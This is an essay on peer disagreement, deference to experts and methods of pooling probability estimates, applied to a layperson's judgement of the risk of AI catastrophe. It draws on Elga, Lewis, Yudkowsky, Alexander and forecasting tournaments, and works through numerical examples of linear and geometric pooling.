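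Adam Elga defends a strict version called the equal weight view. Before you and your friend do the sum, you can estimate how likely you are to be right if your answers differ. Between equals that chance is 50%, and an actual disagreement shouldn't change it. You can't conclude that your friend made the mistake this time, because your only evidence is that their answer differs from yours.

Other philosophers take a steadfast view, on which you may sometimes keep your opinion even though a peer rejects it. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if we had to give up every conclusion we couldn't prove to the other person's satisfaction, we would have almost no beliefs left, since a radical sceptic doubts that the external world exists. A conciliationist can answer that you can move towards someone's opinion without fully adopting it.

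Thomas Kelly has a subtler objection. Suppose two jurors hear the same evidence, which supports a 20% chance of guilt. One juror says 20% and the other says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, so the juror who judged the evidence correctly has to move as far as the one who misjudged it. Kelly first defended a steadfast view and later a compromise, the total evidence view, on which your belief should depend on both the original evidence and what your peers make of it. The juror who judged correctly should then move less. Defenders of Elga's equal weight view can reply that neither juror can tell, from their own point of view, which of them judged correctly.

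Meeting in the middle with one peer at a time also makes the result depend on the order of the meetings, a problem Georgi Gardiner has discussed. Someone at 80% who meets a peer at 40% moves to 60%, and if they then meet a peer at 20% they move to 40%. In the opposite order, they would end at 45%. Hearing everyone first and averaging once avoids the problem and gives about 47%. A layperson who adjusts after each article will probably give too much influence to whichever expert they read last.

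Kelly's dispute with the conciliationists matters more to Hinton and LeCun than to a layperson, who can't see which expert judged the evidence correctly. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) describes a case closer to the layperson's. Adam and Beatrice are peers who have argued at length about whether a tree is an oak. Adam ends up 80% confident that it is, and Beatrice 40%. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that the other two are equally good at identifying them. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 60%.

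If Oliver then looks at the tree himself, he has less information than Adam and Beatrice and less practice in judging it, so he isn't their peer and his impression deserves much less weight than theirs. To estimate how much less, we can treat each opinion as a measurement whose error is its distance from the figure an ideal reasoner would reach. If the errors are independent and don't lean in any known direction, the most accurate weighted average gives each opinion a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its error. If a layperson's typical error is four times an expert's, the expert gets 16/17 of the weight, and estimates of 50% from the layperson and 10% from the expert combine to about 12%.

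Lewis, then a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, compares the two people to a sundial and an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, you learn practically nothing more about the time from the sundial. The comparison works less well for AI, where the experts disagree widely.

### Letting an authority replace your reasons

Linda Zagzebski argues that even one-seventeenth can be too much weight to give your own view. She says that if you have good grounds for thinking an authority is more likely than you to reach the truth, the authority's belief should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them.

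Suppose an authority answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. You disagree with it on 20 of them, and on those the authority is right 14 times and you are right six times. If you follow your own opinion whenever you disagree, you score 82 instead of the 90 you would get by always deferring. You would do better than the authority if you overrode it only in the six cases where you are right, but if you could identify those cases, you would have little need for the authority.

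Jennifer Lackey objects that Zagzebski's view leaves people with no defence against a bad authority. If a trusted religious leader tells his followers that some group of people is inferior, their own reasons for thinking otherwise no longer count, so they have no way to notice that he is wrong. Zagzebski can reply that they should stop trusting a leader who makes monstrous claims, but they can only recognise a claim as monstrous by using their own reasons. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are weighed alongside other evidence.

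Her view fits the layperson of 2022 better. The layperson would have had no reason to hesitate if the LessWrong members who seemed to want them to borrow money for a degree had been authorities in Zagzebski's sense. But someone who can't judge a theory of alignment can still notice that a slow, expensive degree is an odd response to a danger that is supposed to be close. Others in the discussion agreed. One said that taking out loans requires more conviction than the apparent majority on a forum can justify, and another said that grants would pay for most reasonable kinds of training.

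### The case for modesty

Lewis wants people to be much more modest than they are. He thinks that in nearly all cases you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one peer, and very little weight against people who know much more than you. His working rule is to find the experts best placed to answer a question and believe whatever they agree on. If they don't agree, you should have little confidence in any answer.

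Having little confidence in any answer is different from giving a low probability. Someone who hears 1% from one expert and 50% from another, and stays at 1% because "the experts disagree", has adopted the sceptic's estimate.

Lewis's basic argument is that errors tend to cancel. If 100 people estimate something independently, their average typically has about a tenth of the error of a single estimate, though shared sources reduce this benefit considerably. If you are one of the 100, your own reading of the evidence is already in the average, so adjusting the average for it, as people often feel they should, would count it twice.

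Lewis also warns against arguments that seem to settle a question at once. A poll of 38 American economists found them about evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would destroy jobs, and on balance they leaned towards favouring one. They know the argument taught in introductory courses, that it must destroy jobs because employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the legal wage, so they must know something else as well. This reasoning is weaker for alignment, because Lewis assumes that the experts have met the argument that impresses the novice, and most of Field's respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

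People who distrust the experts often point to their biases. Lewis responds by asking, "How are you better?" A reader may reasonably decide that selection has made alignment specialists too pessimistic, but that doesn't make the reader's own estimate more accurate, since a partly biased specialist may still be better informed. Even if the specialists deserve no trust at all, the next step is to look for a better group of experts, well before relying on an amateur's own opinion.

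The standard objection to modesty is that it is self-defeating. Most epistemologists reject strong conciliatory views, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and stop being modest. Lewis admits that he has no complete answer. He notes that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves, and he makes an exception for questions about modesty itself. That exception is a little too convenient. But the objection shows at most that modesty isn't a complete account of how to form beliefs, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to trust their own view of AI.

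Lewis was also the participant in the 2022 discussion who called Yudkowsky a pessimistic outlier. He told the layperson that no reasonable way of combining expert opinion would give an extremely pessimistic result just because Yudkowsky was extremely pessimistic. If 20 specialists all say 10% and one changes to 99%, the average rises to about 14% and the median stays at 10%. LessWrong as a whole had become more pessimistic, but Lewis attributed this mostly to Yudkowsky's influence on its members, and partly to selection and "internet cabin fever".

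He didn't mean this to be reassuring, since he thought a chance of one in ten, or even one in a thousand, was ample reason for concern. He also thought that whether the figure is nearer 10% or 90% matters when choosing a career. He wasn't sure whether the layperson would learn more from studying alignment or from studying whom to trust, but he guessed that the forum's discussions over the next month or two would be more useful than anything available that week. He seems to have been right, since Garfinkel's long examination of Yudkowsky's record appeared two months later.

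### The case against modesty

Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book against what he calls modest epistemology, in the same autumn as Lewis's essay. The two works don't address exactly the same view. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, one reader worried that people would think Yudkowsky was attacking only Lewis's strong version of modesty, when he had a wider range of views in mind.

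Yudkowsky thinks that how far to trust an institution depends on whether anyone gains by correcting its mistakes. He defers completely to the prices of heavily traded shares, because an investor who found a 1% error in them could make a billion dollars. He would likewise suspect that a $20 note that seemed to have lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours was fake or glued down.

His contrasting example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating far too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth. Its governors earn no bonus when the economy does well, and nobody else can set Japan's money supply, so a serious mistake could persist for years. An amateur who read the right economics blogs could therefore know better than the bank. In 2013, under new leadership, the bank announced that it would create huge amounts of money, and Yudkowsky reported that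 the economy promptly grew by 2.3%.

In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett argued that an error in Yudkowsky's bank example undermined a key point of the book. One critic in the discussion agreed that the bank should have created more money, but thought Yudkowsky was wrong about how much the old policy had cost. Another reader said the bank had never really carried out the policy Yudkowsky favoured, so nobody could tell whether it would have worked. Yudkowsky had chosen the example to show that an amateur can recognise an expert mistake. Readers couldn't agree whether he had recognised one, though his theory could be right even if the example is wrong.

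Yudkowsky also argues that modesty leads to absurd conclusions. Most people believe in God, so a person who gives everybody's opinion equal weight should probably believe too. When a defender of modesty answered this argument with "Just no," Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't say the same about other majority opinions.

Lewis has a better answer than "just no". He puts the probability of theism at about 10%. He mostly disregards its popularity, since believers don't reach their faith independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter the field. He gives more weight to the tendency of well-informed people to be atheists. These adjustments seem sensible, but each is a judgement about where religious beliefs come from, and together they change the answer a lot. Lewis concedes that such work starts to look like an inside view. Yudkowsky is right on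 this important point, because people have to use their own judgement to decide whom to defer to.

Lewis has the stronger case on results. He looked at people with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong, and he compares them to venture capitalists, who back many bold ideas hoping a few succeed. These contrarians are right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than not. When one of them disagrees with the consensus, we should become less sure of it, but not adopt the contrarian's view. A reader of Yudkowsky's book suggested that Yudkowsky test his judgement directly by entering a forecasting tournament, where the combined forecast usually beats nearly every individual.

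Yudkowsky's test about incentives is still useful for AI. Nobody can get rich by correcting an estimate of extinction risk that is too low, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. We therefore have no reason to expect any group's estimate to be as reliable as a share price. This justifies some doubt about superforecasters' low estimates and equal doubt about specialists' high ones, since specialists won't lose money if they are wrong either. It doesn't show that a layperson would do better than either group.

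### What an expert adds to the evidence

Deference and independent judgement are less opposed than this quarrel makes them look. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, had already explained how they fit together. Facts leave evidence, experts examine the evidence, and it shapes what they believe:

fact → evidence → expert's belief

An outsider who learns what the expert believes reasons backwards along this chain. The belief suggests that good evidence exists, even if the outsider has no idea what it is, and the evidence suggests that the claim is true. Someone who already has the evidence in full can skip the last link. In symbols,

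P(claim | evidence, expert's belief) = P(claim | evidence)

Statisticians say that the evidence screens off the expert's belief. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night does not change it.

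A person who grasps the evidence only partly still has a lot to learn from an expert. Suppose the evidence that AI is dangerous is either strong or weak. It is strong with probability 80% if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't. An expert reads the evidence correctly 90% of the time and a novice 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both start with a 5% credence that the danger is real. (All these figures are invented.)

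| What the person knows | New credence |
|---|---|
| The novice finds the evidence strong | 6% |
| The novice finds it strong, and so does the expert | 14% |
| The novice finds it strong, but the expert finds it weak | 2% |
| A perfect reader finds it strong, whatever the expert thinks | 17% |

The novice's own judgement is some evidence, but the expert's is much stronger evidence. So a novice who feels convinced should still end up less worried than before if the expert isn't convinced.

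Hardly anyone can read the evidence about AI perfectly. Yudkowsky accepts that people must always rely somewhat on authority, because an expert is more likely to know of counter-evidence that nobody has mentioned, and because judging a step in an argument may take intuitions built over thirty years of work. A reader of his essay added that the arguments people publish are often only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky also named climate change as a subject where the evidence is so varied that checking it yourself is even more hopeless than deciding whom to trust.

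Yudkowsky and his defenders tend to treat alignment as more accessible. One participant in the 2022 discussion told the layperson that they didn't need much machine learning to follow his case. The technical parts mostly come down to statements that nobody knows how to do X, Y or Z, and that a safe system needs at least one of them. A layperson can see that the conclusion follows if those statements are true, but they can't tell whether X, Y and Z are the only routes to safety, or whether someone is about to make one of them work. In the table's terms, they can still read the evidence only a little better than chance.

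### Choosing the experts

The outside view also has limits, and they are worst for the people who most need it. For example, choosing which experts to follow takes some knowledge of the subject.

Lewis gives an example from the early 1940s. Asked whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were coming, specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose correctly between them, you had to know that the question was about physics. Similarly, someone who thinks the question about AI is mainly about software will consult software engineers, and someone who thinks it is about rival agents will consult people who study those.

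Lewis suggests looking at which group changes its mind when the two talk. If explosives experts were persuaded after talking to the physicists, and the physicists didn't change their minds, an outsider could follow the physicists without learning any physics. An outsider could also look at what third parties with access to both groups decided, such as the American and German governments, which both acted as if the physicists might be right.

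These tests give mixed results for AI. Hinton and Bengio moved towards the specialists' view, but the superforecasters who spent weeks in discussion with worried experts hardly changed their views. Governments have commissioned scientific reviews of the danger, which is some evidence that they consider it worth examining, but a review is a much smaller commitment than a Manhattan Project.

He also offers a compromise, in which you use your own judgement to decide which considerations matter to a question and then take the experts' word on how strong each one is. For example, some astronomers thought space travel was impossible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but they weren't experts on whether a rocket could produce it. Anyone who split the question into those two parts would have known to ask a rocket scientist about the second.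 A layperson can do the same for AI by asking different experts about capabilities, harmful goals and society's response.

### Choosing the precedents

Comparing AI with past cases still requires judgement, because forecasters have to choose which cases to use. The right set, which they call a reference class, could be new technologies or arrivals of a more capable species.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of past cases. If an outcome happened in k of n past cases, the rule puts the probability of it happening in the next at (k + 1)/(n + 2). It assumes that we considered every possible frequency equally likely before seeing any cases. Someone who lists 100 major technologies and finds that none of them wiped out humanity gets 1/102, or about 1%. Someone else who lists ten arrivals of a more capable species and decides that an established species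 died out in six of them gets 7/12, or about 58%.

Both lists are invented, and even the reassuring figure is less reliable than it looks, since a list of 1,000 technologies would give about 0.1% without adding any information about AI. A person could try to be fair by combining both classes. A 5% weight on the species comparison gives a combined risk of about 4%, and a 20% weight gives about 12%. The result depends mostly on the weight, and the weight depends on whether AI systems will have goals of their own, which is a large part of what the sceptics and the concerned already disagreed about.

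In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complained that people had stretched the term "outside view" to cover methods with little in common. He had heard them use it for reference classes, extending a trend, deferring to a majority, correcting a suspected bias by a guessed amount, and the feeling that an idea sounds too strange to be true. He put one well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive on both his list of "outside views" and his list of "inside views". He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

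Kokotajlo worried that people were giving weak methods the credibility earned by a strong one. Experiments have shown that people predict better when they use the record of similar cases, such as how late they finished their Christmas shopping in earlier years, but not that a feeling of strangeness is a good guide to AI. Yudkowsky replied that if a new case differs from the past ones more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and shouldn't claim the authority of a reference class. Another reader thought this was only a matter of degree, since assuming that this Christmas will resemble the last ten is also a judgement.

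Both comparisons for AI are analogies by Yudkowsky's test. No earlier technology could make plans, and no earlier species was built by another species and trained to be useful. When somebody says "the outside view" is reassuring or alarming about AI, a layperson should ask which past cases they mean, and whether they chose them before or after seeing which conclusion the cases supported.

### Arguments you can't answer

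When experts and precedents both fail to settle the matter, going back to the arguments and accepting whichever ones you can't refute is not a reliable way to decide. Scott Alexander explains why in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first published in 2013. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around collisions and near misses between planets, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he felt stupid. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him as well, and so did each further round.

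He stopped believing Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive, and their theories contradicted each other, so at least some of the arguments he couldn't answer had to be wrong. He concluded that in ancient history his sense of being convinced was worthless, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe.

The likelihood ratio for being unable to answer an argument is

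P(you can't answer it | it is sound) / P(you can't answer it | it is unsound)

A novice in ancient history might fail to answer 98% of sound arguments and 95% of unsound ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.03, so a novice who gave an argument a 20% chance of being sound should raise that to 20.5% after failing to answer it. An expert who would find the flaw in 70% of unsound arguments fails to answer only 30% of them. The expert's ratio is about 3.3, so the same failure should raise a 20% chance to 45%.

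The reader who distrusted persuasive blogs in 2022 used Alexander's phrase for their own condition. That condition is an equally good reason not to be swept away by a persuasive essay about AI doom or by a persuasive rebuttal, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely. Alexander says that someone in this state should stick with their prior, the credence they had before hearing the argument. In ancient history, he could take that prior from a profession that largely agrees, but the professionals a layperson would turn to on AI disagree with each other.

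People can be helpless in one subject and competent in another, and Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most things. A layperson can find out how helpless they are about AI by repeating his accidental experiment, reading the best case for danger, the best reply and the best answer to that reply, and writing down a probability after each. If they go from 10% to 60%, back to 10% and up to 60% again, they have learned mainly that their own conviction is a poor guide to the truth. If the figure moves less each time and they can say which point moved it, they may be reading the evidence a little better than chance.

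### What a reader without technical knowledge can check

Several of Goldman's criteria rely on facts about how people argue that are visible without technical training. A layperson can check whether someone states the other side's case fairly, answers objections, makes predictions that could fail, and changes their mind when they should.

Readers can check whether a writer is fair by looking for a summary of the opposing view that its own supporters would accept. Failing this check is more informative than passing it. If careful thinkers misrepresent their opponents in 10% of essays and careless ones in 50%, a misrepresentation multiplies the odds that the writer is careless by five, while a fair summary multiplies the odds that the writer is careful by less than two. The check also works better on individuals than on groups. In the 2023 collaboration, both sides summarised each other's arguments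 well and still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred.

Checking whether someone answers objections only works for objections that somebody has already made. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel discusses the idea that AI would leap very abruptly from modest abilities to overwhelming power. He thinks it was unreasonable to be highly confident of this in the early or mid-2000s, because its supporters hadn't yet dealt with many possible counter-arguments. After people published arguments for a more gradual change, a number of readers became more sympathetic to the gradual view. A layperson checking for ignored objections in 2005 could easily have missed the ones that no one had written down.

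Live debates are even worse evidence. A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* who had listened to many cranks found the popular ones very good at debating. They practise more than experts do, explain things in terms closer to the audience's, and point to apparent flaws that only a specialist could explain away. The audience, like the crank, often believes it understands the technical arguments when it doesn't. Written exchanges are safer because each side has time to look things up.

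A person's successful predictions are better evidence of good judgement if they also report the ones that failed. Yudkowsky does this in *Inadequate Equilibria*, where he admits that he endorsed a mistaken theory of obesity and lost a bet to a friend who expected AI to improve faster on certain measures than he did. This somewhat weakens Garfinkel's complaint that Yudkowsky doesn't publicly account for his failures, although a lost bet is much easier to admit than a failed prediction of extinction.

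Changes of mind need more careful interpretation, because gullible people change their minds too, as Alexander did with every new book about Velikovsky. It is a good sign when someone can say what changed their mind and by how much, as Garfinkel did in the published corrections to his own post.

Lewis relays a test of whether an argument should change minds. Someone who believes they have a decisive argument and a sceptic hire a neutral expert to read it. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert moves substantially towards the argument, and the person with the argument pays if not. A layperson could arrange this for a few hundred dollars, and could learn something just from who is willing to accept the bet. The failed persuasion studies resemble a large version of this bet, although their participants weren't neutral. By Lewis's reasoning, both sides should have concluded that their arguments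 were less powerful than they had believed.

Passing all four checks is weaker evidence than it may seem. If each check favoured the view that somebody is careful by 1.8 to 1, and the checks were independent, passing all four would favour it by about ten to one. But the checks are not independent, because a patient, courteous person will tend to pass all of them, so the true figure may be nearer two or three to one. Careful people also disagree about AI, so some of them must be wrong.

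The checks can even favour the wrong side. A law student who commented on Alexander's essay had studied *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law, and found that nearly everyone involved in the eugenics movement had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. Only one justice, Pierce Butler, voted against the law. He gave no reasons, stated neither side's case and answered no objections, but most people now think he was right.

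## Combining the estimates and testing them against a decision

Even after vetting the forecasters as well as they can, a layperson will still have several very different estimates from people who seem careful. A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) gives the example of three climate experts who put the chance of more than one degree of warming in the next 20 years at 30%, 50% and 70%. With equal weights, all the common rules give 50%. The choice of rule matters much more when the estimates are small and far apart, as they are for AI catastrophe.

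### Two kinds of average

The simplest rule, linear pooling, is a weighted average of the probabilities. If person i gives the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The main alternative is a weighted geometric mean of the odds. Write oᵢ for the odds pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). The pooled odds are

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

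and the pooled probability is o / (1 + o). For two people with equal weights, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root.

The 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. With equal weights, the average is 10.1%. The geometric mean of the odds (0.25 and 0.0012) is 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%.

| Weight on the concerned group | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
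|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 0.35% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 16.0% | 7.9% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates of the risk, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose participants who disagreed. With equal weights, the choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of six. Changing the weights as well can change it by a factor of 46.

The combined estimates vary less when the inputs are less extreme. The 2022 tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters, and with these inputs the same six combinations range only from 3.0% to 10.0%. The 2026 LEAP medians for the smaller AI disaster, 62% and 70%, give 66% under both rules.

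The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. They can't replace the 2023 pair of estimates because they are one group's answers under two assumptions. Since the two medians apply to different scenarios, the only way to combine them is a weighted average.

### What each rule preserves

One way to choose a pooling rule is to list the properties it should have. It seems reasonable that if everybody has the same opinions, the pooled opinions should match them, and that the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities people give that event. Dietrich and List report a theorem from the early 1980s that linear pooling is the only rule with both properties, as long as there are more than two possible outcomes.

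Geometric pooling lacks the second property, so it can give odd results. Suppose Ann gives an 18% chance to extinction and 2% to a permanent loss of control without extinction, and Ben gives 2% and 18%. Both therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. If we take the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes, including no catastrophe, and rescale the results to add up to 100%, extinction and loss of control get 6.5% each. The pooled chance of catastrophe is then 13%, although Ann and Ben agreed on 20%.

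Applying the rule to one yes-or-no question at a time would keep the 20%, but the probabilities of the possible outcomes may not add up to 100%. In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, Alex Mennen gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives each event a probability of 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

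Geometric pooling has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. When everybody agrees on the likelihood ratio of new evidence, the pooled result is the same whether people update before or after pooling. Suppose an experiment has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe. The geometric mean of the 2023 medians rises from 1.7% to 4.9% either way. The plain average becomes 25.1% if we pool first and 21.6% if the two groups update first. Dietrich and List object that somebody could manipulate a result that depends on this order by choosing when to reveal the evidence.

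A defender of averaging can answer that the weights should change too. The concerned group gave the experiment's result a higher probability than the sceptics did, so its weight should rise from 50% to 58%. With that correction, averaging also gives 25.1% in either order.

Christian Genest and James Zidek compared averaging with geometric pooling in a 1986 review, and researchers have not agreed on a best rule since. Dietrich and List think averaging represents a group's opinions fairly but is a poor way to find the truth. To find the truth, they prefer geometric pooling when people have the same information. Mennen points out that averaging is clearly right when one adviser's probabilities are sound, the others add nothing, and you don't know which adviser is the good one. A layperson facing two groups that have already heard each other's arguments could reasonably favor either rule.

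### How much notice to take of an extreme estimate

Extreme estimates affect the two rules differently. The sceptics' final answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. Combining each end of that range with the concerned median of 20% moves the average only from 10% to 11%, but moves the geometric mean from 0.05% to 6.7%. The concerned group's answers ranged from 2.4% to 55%. Combining each end of that range with the sceptics' median moves the average from 1.3% to 28%, but the geometric mean only from 0.5% to 3.7%. The result therefore depends heavily on which members' estimates are used to represent each group. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's expert forecasts, and a median shows none of that disagreement.

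A very low estimate deserves attention if it rests on good evidence. A reader of Mennen's post imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, so the average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a very good investment. Someone else replied with a case in which ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine look at the sequence's length and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid, and says 1 in 10. Here the outlier is the one to believe, even though the estimates are the same as in the lottery case.

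The 0.12% may be more like the nine people's figure in the virus example, because sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. If someone held a low estimate of extinction before considering AI in any detail, that estimate isn't strong evidence that AI is safe. But some sceptics reached their low figures after studying how hard it would be to kill everyone, and those figures are evidence. A layperson who pools estimates by geometric mean should check whether the low ones came from prior belief or from study.

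On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the geometric mean scored better than the average, with a logarithmic penalty of 0.370 against 0.392 (lower is better). This is weak support for using it to estimate the risk of extinction, because those questions had answers within a few years and most of the probabilities were less extreme than 0.12%.

### When the answer should lie outside the range

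An average of either kind always falls between the lowest and highest estimates. Sometimes it shouldn't. If several experts start from a low probability and each reaches 90% on separate private evidence, their evidence taken together supports more than 90%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling for such cases. For two people who shared the starting odds o₀ and then saw entirely different evidence, the rule is

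o = o₁ × o₂ / o₀

The same two reports can be reassuring or alarming, depending on where the people began. When two people both end at 25%, the pooled estimate is 10% if they started at 50%, but 50% if they started at 10%.

For the 2023 medians, a shared starting point of 5% gives a combined estimate of 0.6%, 1% gives 2.9%, and 0.1% gives 23%. The last result is higher than either group's estimate because, from a starting point of 0.1%, even the group that ended at 0.12% has become slightly more worried. Nobody knows whether the two groups shared a starting point or what it was, so the formula can't give a layperson a usable answer.

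A related technique, extremising, pushes a pooled estimate towards 0 or 1 by raising its odds to a power a greater than 1:

o′ = oᵃ

Ville Satopää and colleagues tested this method in 2014 on forecasts from 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions, and the method beat both the average and the plain geometric mean. The usual justification is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is sensibly cautious, while the group has enough evidence to be bolder.

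Extremising with a power of 1.5 would lower the 1.7% from the 2023 medians to 0.23%. But the two groups had spent eight weeks exchanging arguments, so they shared much of their information, which removes most of the case for extremising. The formula also treats 50% as the point of ignorance. If the participants had started at 0.1%, pushing their pooled estimate further from 0.1% would raise it from 1.7% to 6.7%. Extremising can reduce accuracy on ordinary questions too. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 worsened the penalty from 0.370 to 0.386.

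### Weights from an examination

Roger Cooke is best known for a method that weights experts by their answers to test questions. Experts answer these along with the real questions, and the organisers already know the test answers or will soon learn them. For each quantity, an expert typically gives three figures, which they judge the true value to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

A perfectly calibrated expert who answers 20 questions should expect one true answer to fall below their lowest figure, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. The calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert with counts of 1, 10, 8 and 1 scores 0.97. One with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges missed half the answers, scores about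 0.0001. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the true answers by giving uselessly wide ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts below a cut-off on calibration get no weight.

This works only if the test questions resemble the real question. An engineer who estimates how often one kind of valve fails can be tested on other valves. Alignment has no comparable test, because there are no past systems more capable than people for which we know whether they took control. The choice of substitute questions would largely determine which group scored better. In the 2022 tournament, for example, questions about AI benchmarks favoured the experts, while questions about hydrogen prices and carbon removal favoured the superforecasters.

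Small probabilities are also hard to check. It takes hundreds of comparable forecasts to distinguish someone whose 0.1% estimates are accurate from someone whose 0.1% estimates should be 1%, but existential catastrophe is a single case.

### Setting the weights by judgement

Without an examination, a layperson has to set the weights using the corrections from the earlier steps. Suppose the two groups from 2023 start with equal weights, and each correction multiplies the ratio of the concerned group's weight to the sceptics' weight. The ranges below are guesses.

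| Correction | Multiplies the ratio by |
|---|---|
| Relevant expertise | 1 to 2 |
| Selection and shared sources | 1/4 to 1 |
| Track record | 1 to 2 |
| All three | 1/4 to 4 |

Most of the gap between the groups came from disagreement about whether AI systems will have harmful goals and whether anyone will stop them. Specialists know more about the goals, which could justify a factor of 2. They have no advantage in judging how society will respond, so a factor of 1 is also defensible.

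Selection could justify a large discount on the pessimists' opinions. In the earlier model, fivefold selection reduced the strength of a pessimist's opinion to about a third on a logarithmic scale, and shared sources could reduce it further. But the Institute also chose the sceptics for their low estimates, and superforecasters share sources too. If both groups need the same discount, the ratio doesn't change.

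On AI benchmarks, experts did better than superforecasters by a ratio of about 3. This track record looks like the firmest correction because it comes from real results, but the table stops at 2 because accuracy about AI capabilities has little bearing on what the two groups of 2023 disagreed about. Both groups gave nearly the same probability of powerful AI by 2100.

The concerned group's weight is 20% if every correction goes against it and 80% if every correction goes in its favour, as shown in the outer rows of the earlier table. Using the geometric midpoint of each range makes the weights equal again.

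A layperson can add their own opinion with a small weight. If they think the risk is 50% and give that estimate a weight of one-seventeenth, as in the earlier example of a novice and an expert, the average rises from 10.1% to 12.4% and the geometric mean from 1.7% to 2.2%. The choice between the average and the geometric mean still affects the result far more than the layperson's opinion does.

### One forecaster's ranking

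Most people who weight experts do it silently. Lifland (2022), in *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, did it in public. Eli Lifland is a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group whose doubts about AI arguments Sempere quoted, and he ranked the sources he would defer to:

1. individuals with great judgement who have spent a great deal of time on forecasting AI risk, such as Joe Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra
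2. the combined forecasts of Samotsvety
3. the combined forecasts of superforecasters
4. AI experts with great judgement who have not spent much time on such forecasts

He gave little weight to everything else he considered, including Metaculus and the large surveys of AI researchers. He thought most respondents had incoherent views because forecasting advanced AI isn't their job. Their forecasts for tasks and for occupations differ by more than fifty years, which supports his view.

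The ranking is useful because it treats knowledge of the subject and judgement as separate requirements. But its main criterion is "great judgement", and nobody has tested the people at the top on questions like this one. Lifland put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 35%. Someone with that view will tend to see good judgement in people who take the danger seriously, and so will tend to rank them highly.

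Lifland also put his own group above superforecasters, though he admitted that he was biased. He had some evidence, since three of the group's members finished in the top four on a forecasting platform where superforecasters also competed. He also mentioned two questions on which he thought superforecasters had been overconfident. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, for instance, they put the chance of no invasion at 84%, while he put it at 55%. A reader pointed out that it is easy to find a group's mistakes if you look only at cases where it was wrong. All this evidence was about short-term questions.

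The group's forecast depends heavily on who is in it. Lifland reported that eleven forecasters gave a combined 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first, with individual answers from 3% to 91.5%. He also reported a figure of 14% for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. Estimates from the individuals he ranks first are not very stable either, since Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

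Michael Dickens ranked the sources differently. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, he preferred the estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord, to those of every forecasting platform and expert survey. Dickens put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%, but called his own numbers poorly thought out. He suspected that tournament participants with very low estimates didn't understand alignment, but wondered whether that suspicion was biased. Someone who distrusts multi-step arguments could just as easily put superforecasters first. A layperson can avoid some of this circularity by writing down a ranking, with reasons, before looking at anyone's percentages.

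### Keeping the disagreement

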